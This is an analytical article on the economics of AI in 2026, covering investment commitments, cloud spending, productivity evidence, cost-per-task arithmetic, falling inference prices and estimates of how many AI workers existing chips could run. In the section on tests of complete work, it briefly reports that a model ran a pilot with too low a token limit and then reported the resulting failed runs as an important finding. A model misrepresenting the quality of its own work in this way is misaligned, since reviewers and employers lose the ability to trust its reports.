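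These results suggest that Anthropic's immediate problem is a shortage of compute, since a company with too few customers wouldn't pay extra for more capacity. The greater risk is its commitment to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within 12 months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) says the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments.

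If revenue stopped growing, the payments due in the next year would take up all of it. If revenue grew by 20% a quarter, less than half the latest rate, Anthropic would bring in about $110 billion that year. That would cover the payments, but Anthropic would still have to pay its staff and other costs. The full $895.4 billion in commitments is 13 times its current annual revenue, and makes sense only if Anthropic expects to become several times larger.

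OpenAI is in a similar position. It forecast a loss of $14 billion for 2026 in internal documents, according to the PC Gamer report cited earlier.

### How cloud companies pay for data centres

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, so the large cloud companies do much of the initial spending. Capital spending by Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to be more than the cash the companies' operations bring in.

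Free cash flow is the money a company has left from its operations after capital spending. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had $62 billion of it in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend $1 trillion between them in 2027.

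Big Tech companies are not about to run out of money. Meta still has more than $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026). But its shares fell 7% after it reported its results, and Phillips argues that the AI boom now depends on investors' willingness to keep funding it.

Van Nieuwerburgh describes how companies increasingly move data centres into separate businesses. Outside investors provide some of the money, and the business borrows the rest against rent that a technology company has agreed to pay. Meta, for example, has agreed to provide 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will start renting the sites in 2028 and 2029. These arrangements let companies build more than they could pay for alone. They also spread the risk to lenders, who may struggle to tell how much they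 could lose if a few large tenants get into trouble.

A data centre needs the same income whether or not it was built with borrowed money, but late income is a bigger problem for a company that borrowed. That company has to pay interest on time, and may have to sell the site or default if it can't, while a company that paid for the site from its own profits can wait for customers to arrive.

### What AI has added to the economy so far

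If AI were already doing a large share of paid work, the economy should be producing more for each hour people work. Furman (2026), a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, describes signs of this as "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the boom's effect on American GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which don't count towards American GDP, so it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the effect of higher share prices on spending brings the figure to 0.6%.

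Van Nieuwerburgh has made a much stronger claim, telling Columbia Business School that the United States would "basically be in a recession right now without data centers". Furman's treatment of imports could explain much of the difference. Both describe the effects of building data centres, which would be much the same even if the chips inside never did any useful work.

In July, Furman told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to productivity growth since 2019. That is worth roughly $160 billion a year in the United States, less than the $220 billion a year needed to repay one year of global AI investment at the current rate. He estimates that perhaps 10% of companies have worked out how to get clear gains from AI, and that most have yet to use it on a large scale. Federal Reserve economists similarly found in *Artificial Intelligence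 and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that most companies use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs and productivity are small so far.

Furman expects the gains to grow, with productivity rising by about 2.5% a year instead of 1.5%. Six years of that extra growth would make American output about 6% higher, or $1.9 trillion a year at today's size. AI companies would have to keep about 85% of that gain to pay for the 183 gigawatts expected by 2032. But American data centres also serve foreign customers. If world output rose by 6%, AI companies would need to keep only about a quarter of the gain. Even growth far below Silicon Valley's hopes could therefore justify the spending, if the gains spread worldwide.

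Programming is the best place to look for early gains, because programmers have adopted AI faster than most workers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a 2026 study by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. Another 2026 study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, also measured finished software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

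The two results are compatible, because writing code is only part of producing software. People still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and get it to users. If writing code made up 36% of the work behind each release, making it 2.8 times faster would raise releases by 30%. Even infinitely fast coding would raise them by only 56%, unless AI also sped up the rest of the work.

Estimates of what AI is worth depend heavily on what is measured. For a programmer paid $100,000, 180% more code might seem to be worth $180,000 a year, but 30% more releases are worth about $30,000, and less if few people use the extra software. AI companies charge for the tokens a model processes, so they earn money from the extra code whether or not it leads to a release. Their revenue can grow faster than the benefit to customers for a while, but customers will eventually cut back if they don't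 see results.

### Too little investment, or too much

Investment in AI may still be too small compared with the value of the work AI could do. Companies invest about $1 trillion a year in AI, while the world pays $50 trillion a year for labour. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecast that developers would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year before 2030, based on revenue tripling each year. Anthropic's revenue has grown twelvefold in a year. Developers are also paying extra for scarce compute. Productivity gains may be low because most companies have barely begun to use AI, in which case much of the benefit is still to come. If AI companies keep only a small part of the value they create, they will invest less than would be best for everyone.

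That last point is a good reason for society to want more investment, but it gives investors little reason to provide it. If customers keep most of the benefit, AI could be enormously valuable to the world while many of the companies that built it lose money.

The main argument that spending has run ahead of returns is about timing. Companies have committed to pay for equipment that may be out of date in three to six years, while their revenue depends on customers who can leave at any time. Anthropic's growth has slowed, its margin has shrunk and prices are falling. Cloud companies have used up most of their spare cash and are turning to lenders. Researchers who measured finished work found gains much smaller than the increase in AI use. Wachter and Wachter warn that the biggest spenders risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment.

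Both cases depend on how fast revenue grows. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five largest spenders will have invested about $1.8 trillion more between 2024 and 2027 than they would have at their 2022 rate. Repaying that would take about $410 billion a year, six times Anthropic's current revenue. Other developers already earn part of that $410 billion, and the cloud companies earn some of it from their own products.

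Suppose total AI revenue today were no larger than Anthropic's. If it tripled every year, it would reach $410 billion in the spring of 2028, early enough to repay most of the equipment. If it grew by 50% a year, which would be exceptional in almost any other industry, it would not reach that level until early 2031, when servers bought in 2026 would have about a year of useful life left.

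## What it costs to have a model do a person's task

AI revenue can keep growing only if customers find that a model does some of their work more cheaply, or better, than a person would. For a single task, the person's cost is the hourly wage times the hours the task takes. The model's cost is

cost of one finished task = (running cost + checking cost) ÷ success rate

Running cost is the price of the inference used in one attempt, and checking cost is the pay of whoever decides whether the result is good enough. Dividing their sum by the success rate gives the average cost of a finished task, including failed attempts. If one attempt in four succeeds, the customer pays for four attempts and four checks on average.

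### A 90-minute task

In tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved software tasks that take people one to two hours. The median cost of a successful attempt was $1.29. Take a 90-minute task, an engineer who costs $120 an hour and needs 20 minutes to check each attempt, and a model that fails half the time:

($1.29 + $40) ÷ 0.5 ≈ $83

The engineer would cost $180, and the full cost of using the model is 46% of that. Checking accounts for 97% of the model's full cost, which is why the full cost is so much higher than the cost ratio (the running cost of an attempt divided by the person's pay for the task), which is under 1%.

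The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cost of one finished task |
|---|---|
| As above | $83 |
| Inference is free | $80 |
| Inference costs ten times as much | $106 |
| Checking takes 5 minutes | $23 |
| Checking takes 40 minutes | $163 |
| 80% of attempts succeed | $52 |
| 20% of attempts succeed | $206 |
| Software checks the result for nothing | $3 |

A reliable automatic test cuts the cost here by 97%, while cheaper inference barely changes it. This is one reason programming and mathematics have been the easiest work to hand over to models.

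The formula assumes that a failed task can succeed on another try. METR points this out in a July 2026 note on measuring agents (models that work through many steps on their own, using tools such as a code editor). The note covers cost-of-pass, a version of the formula that leaves out the cost of checking, which gives the expected cost only if each retry is independent of the last. In practice a model may fail the same task every time. A cautious employer would then try the model once and give the failures to the engineer. The average cost would be $1.29 + $40 + 0.5 × $180, or about $131, which is still a saving but a much smaller one.

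With either approach, trying the model is worthwhile if an attempt and its check together cost less than the success rate times the person's pay. In the example, that requires a success rate of at least 23%.

Longer tasks can be a better bargain if checking takes up a smaller share of the time. An engineer would charge $960 for an eight-hour task. If running the model costs 3% of that, checking each attempt takes an engineer an hour, and half of the attempts succeed, a finished task costs about $298, or 31% of the engineer's price. But models fail most often on long tasks, and their mistakes may be hardest to spot there.

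### Ord's case that agents are becoming more expensive

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a person needs, regardless of how long the model takes. Time horizons have grown exponentially, from a few seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to several hours by late 2025, and many forecasts of automation extend that trend.

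In December 2025, Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that these forecasts leave out an essential number, the cost per task. Over the same period, models' parameter counts had grown about 4,000-fold and the tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. Developers had found large efficiencies, but part of the progress might still have come from spending more. If horizons and the cost per task both triple each year, a model's price relative to a person stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, the best models become less competitive with people on cost even as they become more capable.

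METR couldn't work out this cost from its total spending because it runs each model until more compute no longer helps, and sometimes well past that point. So Ord used a METR chart of the time horizon each model reaches at different levels of spending per task, and divided the spending by the time horizon to get an hourly cost.

Each curve has a "sweet spot" where the hourly cost is lowest, and extra spending beyond it brings diminishing returns. Ord also marked a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. xAI's Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its sweet spot and $13 at the start of its final plateau. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 an hour at its sweet spot and $350 at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, as much as the human engineers in METR's data.

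The figures for GPT-5 imply that the budget per task rose roughly 25-fold, from about $10 to $240, while the horizon less than tripled.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at saturation. Ord concluded that METR's trend partly reflects an unsustainable rise in inference spending, and that practical use would increasingly lag behind the trend.

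Ord called this moderate evidence and listed its weaknesses. The chart covered few models, and Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date. METR had also estimated the cost of OpenAI's newer models from the prices of an older one, o1, so the true costs could be several times lower.

### A reply based on individual tasks

A reply posted on LessWrong in 2026 reached the opposite conclusion from METR's records of individual attempts. For each model, it considered the tasks the model had solved that were 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's time horizon. It then divided the estimated cost of each attempt by the cost of a person doing the same task.

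For recent frontier models, the median ratio of the model's cost to the person's was about 3%, or $3.60 for work that would take a $120-an-hour engineer one hour. This ratio did not trend upward as models' time horizons grew from minutes to hours. Among the tasks that models solved, longer ones did not have higher cost ratios than shorter ones.

An "affordable" time horizon measures how a spending limit would affect progress. It is the longest task for which a model has at least a 50% chance of both succeeding and staying within the limit. With no limit, the horizon of models released since the start of 2024 doubled about every three months. With a limit of one thirty-second of the human cost, or $3.75 for each hour of the engineer's work, it still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months. On this evidence, cost is not slowing automation beyond the limits set by what models can do, though employers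 willing to spend more could automate some tasks sooner.

### Why the two methods disagree

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's results on tasks of every length. Solving a few eight-hour tasks therefore raises the model's horizon, though the horizon may still be well below eight hours.

A model might solve most three-hour tasks for $3 each and a few eight-hour tasks for $90 each. To get credit for all of these, it needs a budget of $90 per task. If its horizon is three hours, Ord's method divides $90 by three to get $30 an hour, while the reply's method gives $1 an hour for the typical three-hour task.

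Similarly, in the reply's data, raising GPT-5's limit above $10 per task lengthened its horizon mainly because the model could now finish tasks of four to 16 hours. Dividing the larger budget by the much shorter horizon made ordinary tasks look expensive. The reply estimates that this method overstated the typical hourly cost by nine to 64 times, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, any trend across them is also unreliable.

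But the reply's 3% is a low estimate because it counts only successful attempts. At a model's time horizon, there is one failure for every success. If failures cost the same as successes, the ratio becomes 6%. If they cost ten times as much, because the model keeps trying until its budget runs out, it becomes 33%. The author found that including failures raised the ratio noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed attempts cost a lot, but made little difference for most other models.

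The tasks that a model solves may also be unusually easy for their length. To test this, the author repeated the analysis at the task length where models succeed 80% of the time. The ratios stayed well below 1 with no upward trend, although o1 and o1-preview were notably more expensive. The cost estimates were rough because METR's records did not separate input tokens from output tokens, which usually cost more. None of the figures include the time a person would spend checking the work.

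METR's note on metrics helps to explain how both analyses can describe the same models. It treats performance as a curve that depends on spending. A single number is enough when the curve flattens early, but not when more spending keeps improving the result. Giving every task the same large budget also measures something different from letting an agent stop when it has finished. Ord's figures are closer to the fixed-budget measure, while the reply's are closer to what an agent spends when it can stop on its own.

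The note proposes several ways to compare the agent's curve with a person's. One is the "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person given the same money. Another is the point where the next dollar would achieve more if spent on a person, which is where an employer should stop paying for the agent. METR thinks that on most tasks today, agents' returns diminish faster than people's. That supports Ord's point about pushing a model to its limit, but an employer can avoid most of the expense by capping the agent's budget.

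For tasks within a model's ordinary range, the reply is better supported. Even at the pessimistic 33%, the model would be cheaper than the engineer, before counting the cost of checking its work. METR's note also recommends counting every cost, including that of the experiments an agent runs, which could be large in research.

### The falling price of a given result

A model that is too expensive when it first learns to do a task may not stay so for long. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell among the models that offered the best value. It combines token prices from between April 2024 and November 2025 with the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks.

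On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5). On a mathematics test it fell 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9). SWE-bench Verified tests programming, which is the closest of the three to paid work. The estimated fall there was 4.7-fold, but it rests on only 13 data points, and the interval (0.7 to 32) includes values below 1, which would mean the cost rose.

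Gundlach and colleagues also estimated why prices fell. Anyone can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Prices for these models on the science questions fell 4.6-fold a year, and the team attributes the remaining difference to shrinking profit margins elsewhere. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 1.4, and better methods the rest:

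1.15 (margins) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.2 (methods) ≈ 5.3

A newer estimate from Epoch AI puts the rate of decline higher. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of reaching a given score across five benchmarks falls by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. At the start of 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond with an OpenAI o3 model cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Prices fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score, at 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later.

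Ord's highest figure for o3, $350 an hour, is 2.9 times what the engineer cost. If o3's price fell fivefold a year, it would match the engineer's in eight months, and if it fell 13-fold, in five. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain gave a similar answer to Ord's wider argument about inference. It gives the example of a $50,000 task that costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

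These estimates probably overstate how fast the price of finished work is falling. Most of the benchmarks are exams or games, where no one needs to review the output. One reader of Roodman and Bye's summary expected the total cost of completed work, including retries and a person's approval, to fall much more slowly. Another pointed out that AI companies have been losing money, so investors may be paying for part of the price cuts.

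*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses more than 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026, but prices adjusted for the improving quality of the models on sale roughly halved each year. That is far slower than 13-fold a year, probably in part because the faster estimates follow the cheapest way to reach a score, which many customers don't use. Zhu's estimate is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the estimated yearly price change by two thirds.

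Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell.

### Why bills rise all the same

Customers rarely stay with the same level of performance as it gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose three- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. The better models were larger and reasoned for longer.

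Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has a list price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, considerably less than Fable 5.1's (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Customers can pay double to get answers 2.5 times as fast. But in tests by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 used almost four times as many tokens as the median competitor. On average, each task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 (O’Shei 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*).

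That is about 20 times GPT-5's $1.29, although the tasks were different. An expensive model can still be good value if it fails less often. The table applies the formula to a 90-minute task with a 20-minute check, assuming that the cheap model succeeds half the time, the expensive one succeeds 80% of the time, and the checker earns the same wage as the worker.

| Hourly wage | Person | Model at $1.29 an attempt | Model at $26.54 an attempt |
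|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $180 | $83 | $83 |
| $30 | $45 | $23 | $46 |

For the engineer's task, the two models cost the same, because the expensive model fails less often and so needs fewer checks. For the $30 worker's task, the expensive model costs slightly more than the person. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) similarly observe that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. They built their benchmark around fields such as chip design, law and finance, where they expect the best models to matter most. In other fields, employers have good reason to try a cheap model first and save the expensive one for tasks the cheap one can't do.

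People also give models more work as the models improve. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. Outside the company, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

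If the price per token had fallen at a rate of 13-fold a year over those seven months, it would have dropped to less than a quarter of its starting level. A researcher using 50 times as many tokens would still have paid about 11 times as much.

### What employers spend and what they get

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) is the most detailed published account of heavy use. It describes researchers who run several coding agents at once throughout the day. OpenAI says its agents can now do the work of a "research intern", carrying out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results.

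OpenAI also reports that agents are taking on more complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. By the break-even rule, doubling the success rate doubles what an attempt is worth. A three-hour task costs $360 when a person does it at $120 an hour. An employer could justify spending up to $90 on an agent's attempt and its check if agents succeeded at a quarter of such tasks, and up to $180 if they succeeded at half.

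Very heavy use of AI is harder to justify as a saving on wages. Suppose a researcher uses $2,000 of AI a day at list prices, giving agents three-hour tasks that they complete successfully half the time. If the researcher costs $120 an hour, each task saves an average of $180 in wages, or $140 after a 20-minute check. The researcher would have to hand over 15 of these tasks a day to cover the bill, and checking them would take five hours. A researcher who cost $300 an hour would need to hand over about six. A developer such as OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models, and faster research may be worth far more to it than the wages it saves.

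Bills for heavy use can also grow very quickly. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimates the recent growth in researchers' use, valued at list prices. At that pace, a bill of $2,000 a day would reach $16,000 a day in three months. OpenAI can give its own staff priority on its chips, but few other employers could let their bills grow that fast.

Some companies are already struggling with the bills. *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee’* (Rogelberg, 2026) takes its title from Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning, who was describing his own team. Uber's chief technology officer said the company had used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools by April. Uber had ranked employees on leaderboards to encourage use of the tools, and such rankings reward using more tokens whether or not the work is useful.

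Catanzaro's remark is weak evidence that AI costs more than people for the same work. A deep learning team needs compute for its experiments however many people it employs, and that compute can cost more than the staff, as equipment can in a physics laboratory. To compare the cost of AI with the cost of people, an employer would need to know how much work the compute replaced.

Rogelberg also cites a 2024 MIT study that found automation would be economically viable in only 23% of roles where vision is central to the work. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it assessed computer vision before general-purpose agents could use software or work for hours. Its percentage is of little use for estimating the cost of automating office work today.

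Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports on a survey of 1,106 employed American adults that Epoch AI ran with the polling company Ipsos. One in five said that AI now does work they used to give to a colleague or contractor.

### Tests on complete pieces of work

Models succeed less often when they have to produce work that an employer would accept without changes. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work.

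Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% does not mean that 65% of the work was finished. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An inattentive reviewer could have believed it, and the formula leaves out the cost of mistakes that reviewers miss.

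*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with the two newest models and four others, and none met the standard for an employee.

A failed attempt can still save time if it is a good draft. If an engineer spends 20 minutes checking the result of a 90-minute task and another 40 minutes fixing it, the task costs about $121 instead of $180. The saving disappears once checking and repairs take as long as doing the task from scratch. Epoch AI found that Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

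Freelance projects show a similar gap, but it is closing quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the work. At its release, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

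For a project that would cost $1,000 from a freelancer, that raises the most a client should pay for an attempt and its check from $25 to $158. If checking takes an hour at $120, the check alone would have cost nearly five times the old limit. The new limit leaves $38 to run the model. A success rate of 50% would leave $380, enough to pay for even the most expensive models on many projects.

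## How many AI workers the world's chips could run

GPT-5 could finish a 90-minute programming task for little more than a dollar, but it couldn't do all such tasks in the world at once, because each running copy of a model takes up part of a chip and the supply of chips is limited. Here, an AI worker means the amount of inference that does as much work as one full-time person, on tasks AI can do. The number of AI workers depends on how many tokens the chips can produce in a day and how many tokens a day's work takes.

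### What limits a chip's output

For every token, a chip must do arithmetic and fetch data from memory. The arithmetic takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, plus some more to relate the token to the text before it. The data is the model's parameters and a stored record of the earlier text, called the cache. The chip can do both at once, so the slower one determines how fast it processes tokens.

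Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the case of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second. Reading all the parameters once therefore takes

500 GB ÷ 576,000 GB per second ≈ 0.87 milliseconds

Each reading produces one token for every user the rack is serving, so serving more users at once produces more tokens per reading. With requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, 100 simultaneous users would get about 109,000 tokens a second in total, and 870 users would get about 670,000. Beyond that point the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and adding users only makes everyone's answers slower.

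Long inputs, or contexts, reduce output sharply. A model relates each token to all the earlier ones, so the arithmetic for this step grows with the square of the input's length. The cache also grows, from about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens to 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000, and the chip must reread all of it for each new token.

Epoch AI checked its calculation against 111 test runs. The chips reached only about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, so Epoch AI lowered its estimate of a rack's output by more than a third, to 400,000 tokens a second. At that rate, the 27,000 GB200 racks sold by the end of 2025 could produce about 11 billion tokens a second on short requests. Another 21,000 racks of the newer GB300 chips bring the total to 20 billion.

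| Input for every 1,000 tokens of output | Typical use | Output of all GB200 and GB300 chips, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | General questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | Average coding request by an agent | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | Long coding session | 500 million |

These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, so the world total is higher.

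The figure for long sessions is probably too low for real agents. Epoch AI treats every request as new, but at every step an agent resends its earlier instructions, code and results to the model along with anything new. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents account for 7.3 trillion tokens on the model marketplace OpenRouter and people for 1.4 trillion, and that agents are mostly rereading earlier text. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a test built from real coding sessions in which the cache already holds more than 95% of the input. If the cache holds 95% of a 128,000-token input, reading the rest takes about a tenth of the arithmetic needed to read it all.

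Memory then becomes the main limit. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, so after loading Kimi K2.6 it has room for about 2,900 caches of 4.5 gigabytes, or 40 per chip.

### OpenAI's 7 million AI workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many AI workers OpenAI could run. Its first step was to estimate GPT-5's daily token output from both hardware and usage.

OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used roughly 44% of them, or 480,000, for inference. Chips reach only 5% to 30% of their rated speed during inference, so Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's inference chips performed about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. It guessed that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token would take 100 to 600 billion FLOP. The chips could then produce between 17 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

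The usage figures gave a result near the bottom of that range. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day, at an assumed 4,000 tokens each, and Epoch AI added a quarter as much again for software that calls the model directly:

4 billion × 4,000 × 1.25 = 20 trillion tokens a day

Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion.

Epoch AI then needed the number of tokens in a person's workday. One measure is the speed of human thought, which it put at 380 words a minute:

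380 × 60 × 8 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 240,000 tokens a day

Dividing 19 trillion tokens by this figure gives about 80 million AI workers. The other measure uses METR's software tasks. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day of work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens. That gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million AI workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate depends most on the number of tokens in a workday, for which the two measures differ by a factor of up to 33. METR's tasks are the better guide for programming, because they show how many tokens the model uses to finish a job. They may be a poor guide for other work, since Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need.

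Seven million workers is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but OpenAI couldn't spare the chips to run them because it was already using those chips to answer ChatGPT's users.

### Dividing by the speed of the brain

An older method divides the available compute by an estimate of the brain's computing speed, usually around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. For OpenAI's inference chips in 2025, this gives

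10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 115,000

Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000, about a seventieth of its own estimate. Part of the gap exists because the method assumes that a brain works 24 hours a day. Assuming eight-hour days instead would triple the result.

Most of the gap exists because GPT-5 needs much less computing for each token than the brain would. With 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it could generate between 1,700 and 10,000 tokens a second, while a person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about eight tokens a second. Estimating from the brain would be useful if future models needed as much computing as a brain to do a person's job. For work that models already do, measuring the computing they use is more reliable. The brain's computing speed is also very uncertain, and a tenfold error in it changes the estimated number of AI workers tenfold.

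### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count agents instead of tokens. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model such as the one behind Claude Code or Codex. Fast memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 and converted them into GB300-equivalent chips. They then multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each can run. The chips could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once, according to the full report, which is listed on Epoch AI's economic impact page.

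An agent can work 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40, so those agents would supply as many hours as roughly 140 million to 700 million employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

This estimate depends most on the choice of model. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run, the same hardware could support about 1.9 billion agents. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip in a benchmark that NVIDIA describes as running on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Dividing 1.9 billion by 57.5 implies about 33 million chips. The frontier range would then be only one to five agents per chip.

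The benchmark imitates agents at work reasonably well. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, it replays real coding sessions and keeps every simulated agent active for the whole test. It measures how many sessions a chip can sustain at an acceptable speed, but doesn't test the quality of the agents' work.

Li and Bye's estimate is also an upper limit in other ways. It assumes that all the chips run agents and none train models, and that there is enough work to keep the agents busy at night and at weekends. Owners must also find enough power for the chips. At half a million chips per gigawatt, 33 million would need about 66 gigawatts, twice as much as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 combined.

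### Why the estimates differ so much

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the whole world's compute could support 6.8 million digital employees, close to Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone, but it accounts for speed separately. It estimates that these digital employees would write as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people, but would be no faster than people at clicking through ordinary office software, because agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

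Combining Epoch AI's May model with its workday estimate gives another figure for the number of AI workers. Kimi K2.6 is about as capable as GPT-5, so it is fair to assume that it would use 800,000 to 8 million tokens per workday. With 25,000-token requests, 6 billion tokens a second comes to 518 trillion a day, enough for 65 to 650 million AI workers.

| Estimate | What it counts | Result | Assumption that matters most |
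|---|---|---|---|
| Brain method, OpenAI in 2025 | Brains' worth of computing speed | About 100,000 | Speed of the brain |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Workdays of output from OpenAI's inference chips | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) | Tokens in a workday |
| 01.me, March 2026 | Digital employees on the world's compute | 6.8 million | How much faster than a person each one works |
| Epoch AI's May 2026 model, converted to workdays | Workdays of output from GB200 and GB300 chips | 65 to 650 million | Length of the context |
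| Li and Bye, October 2026 | Frontier agents running at once on chips shipped in 2025–2027 | 33 to 171 million | Which model they run |

These figures are estimates of how much work AI could do at once if the right tasks were available. They are not forecasts of job losses, because every occupation requires some work that current models can't do.

### How fast supply is growing

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that total arithmetic capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped has grown faster, at 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. Because the slower-growing of the two eventually sets the limit, the May model projects that the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size will grow 3.4-fold a year.

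Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. New chips' ability to run agents has improved much more than their arithmetic speed. In the DeepSeek benchmark, a GB300 ran 41 times as many agents as an H200, although its rated speed for 4-bit arithmetic is only about 7.5 times the H200's for 8-bit.

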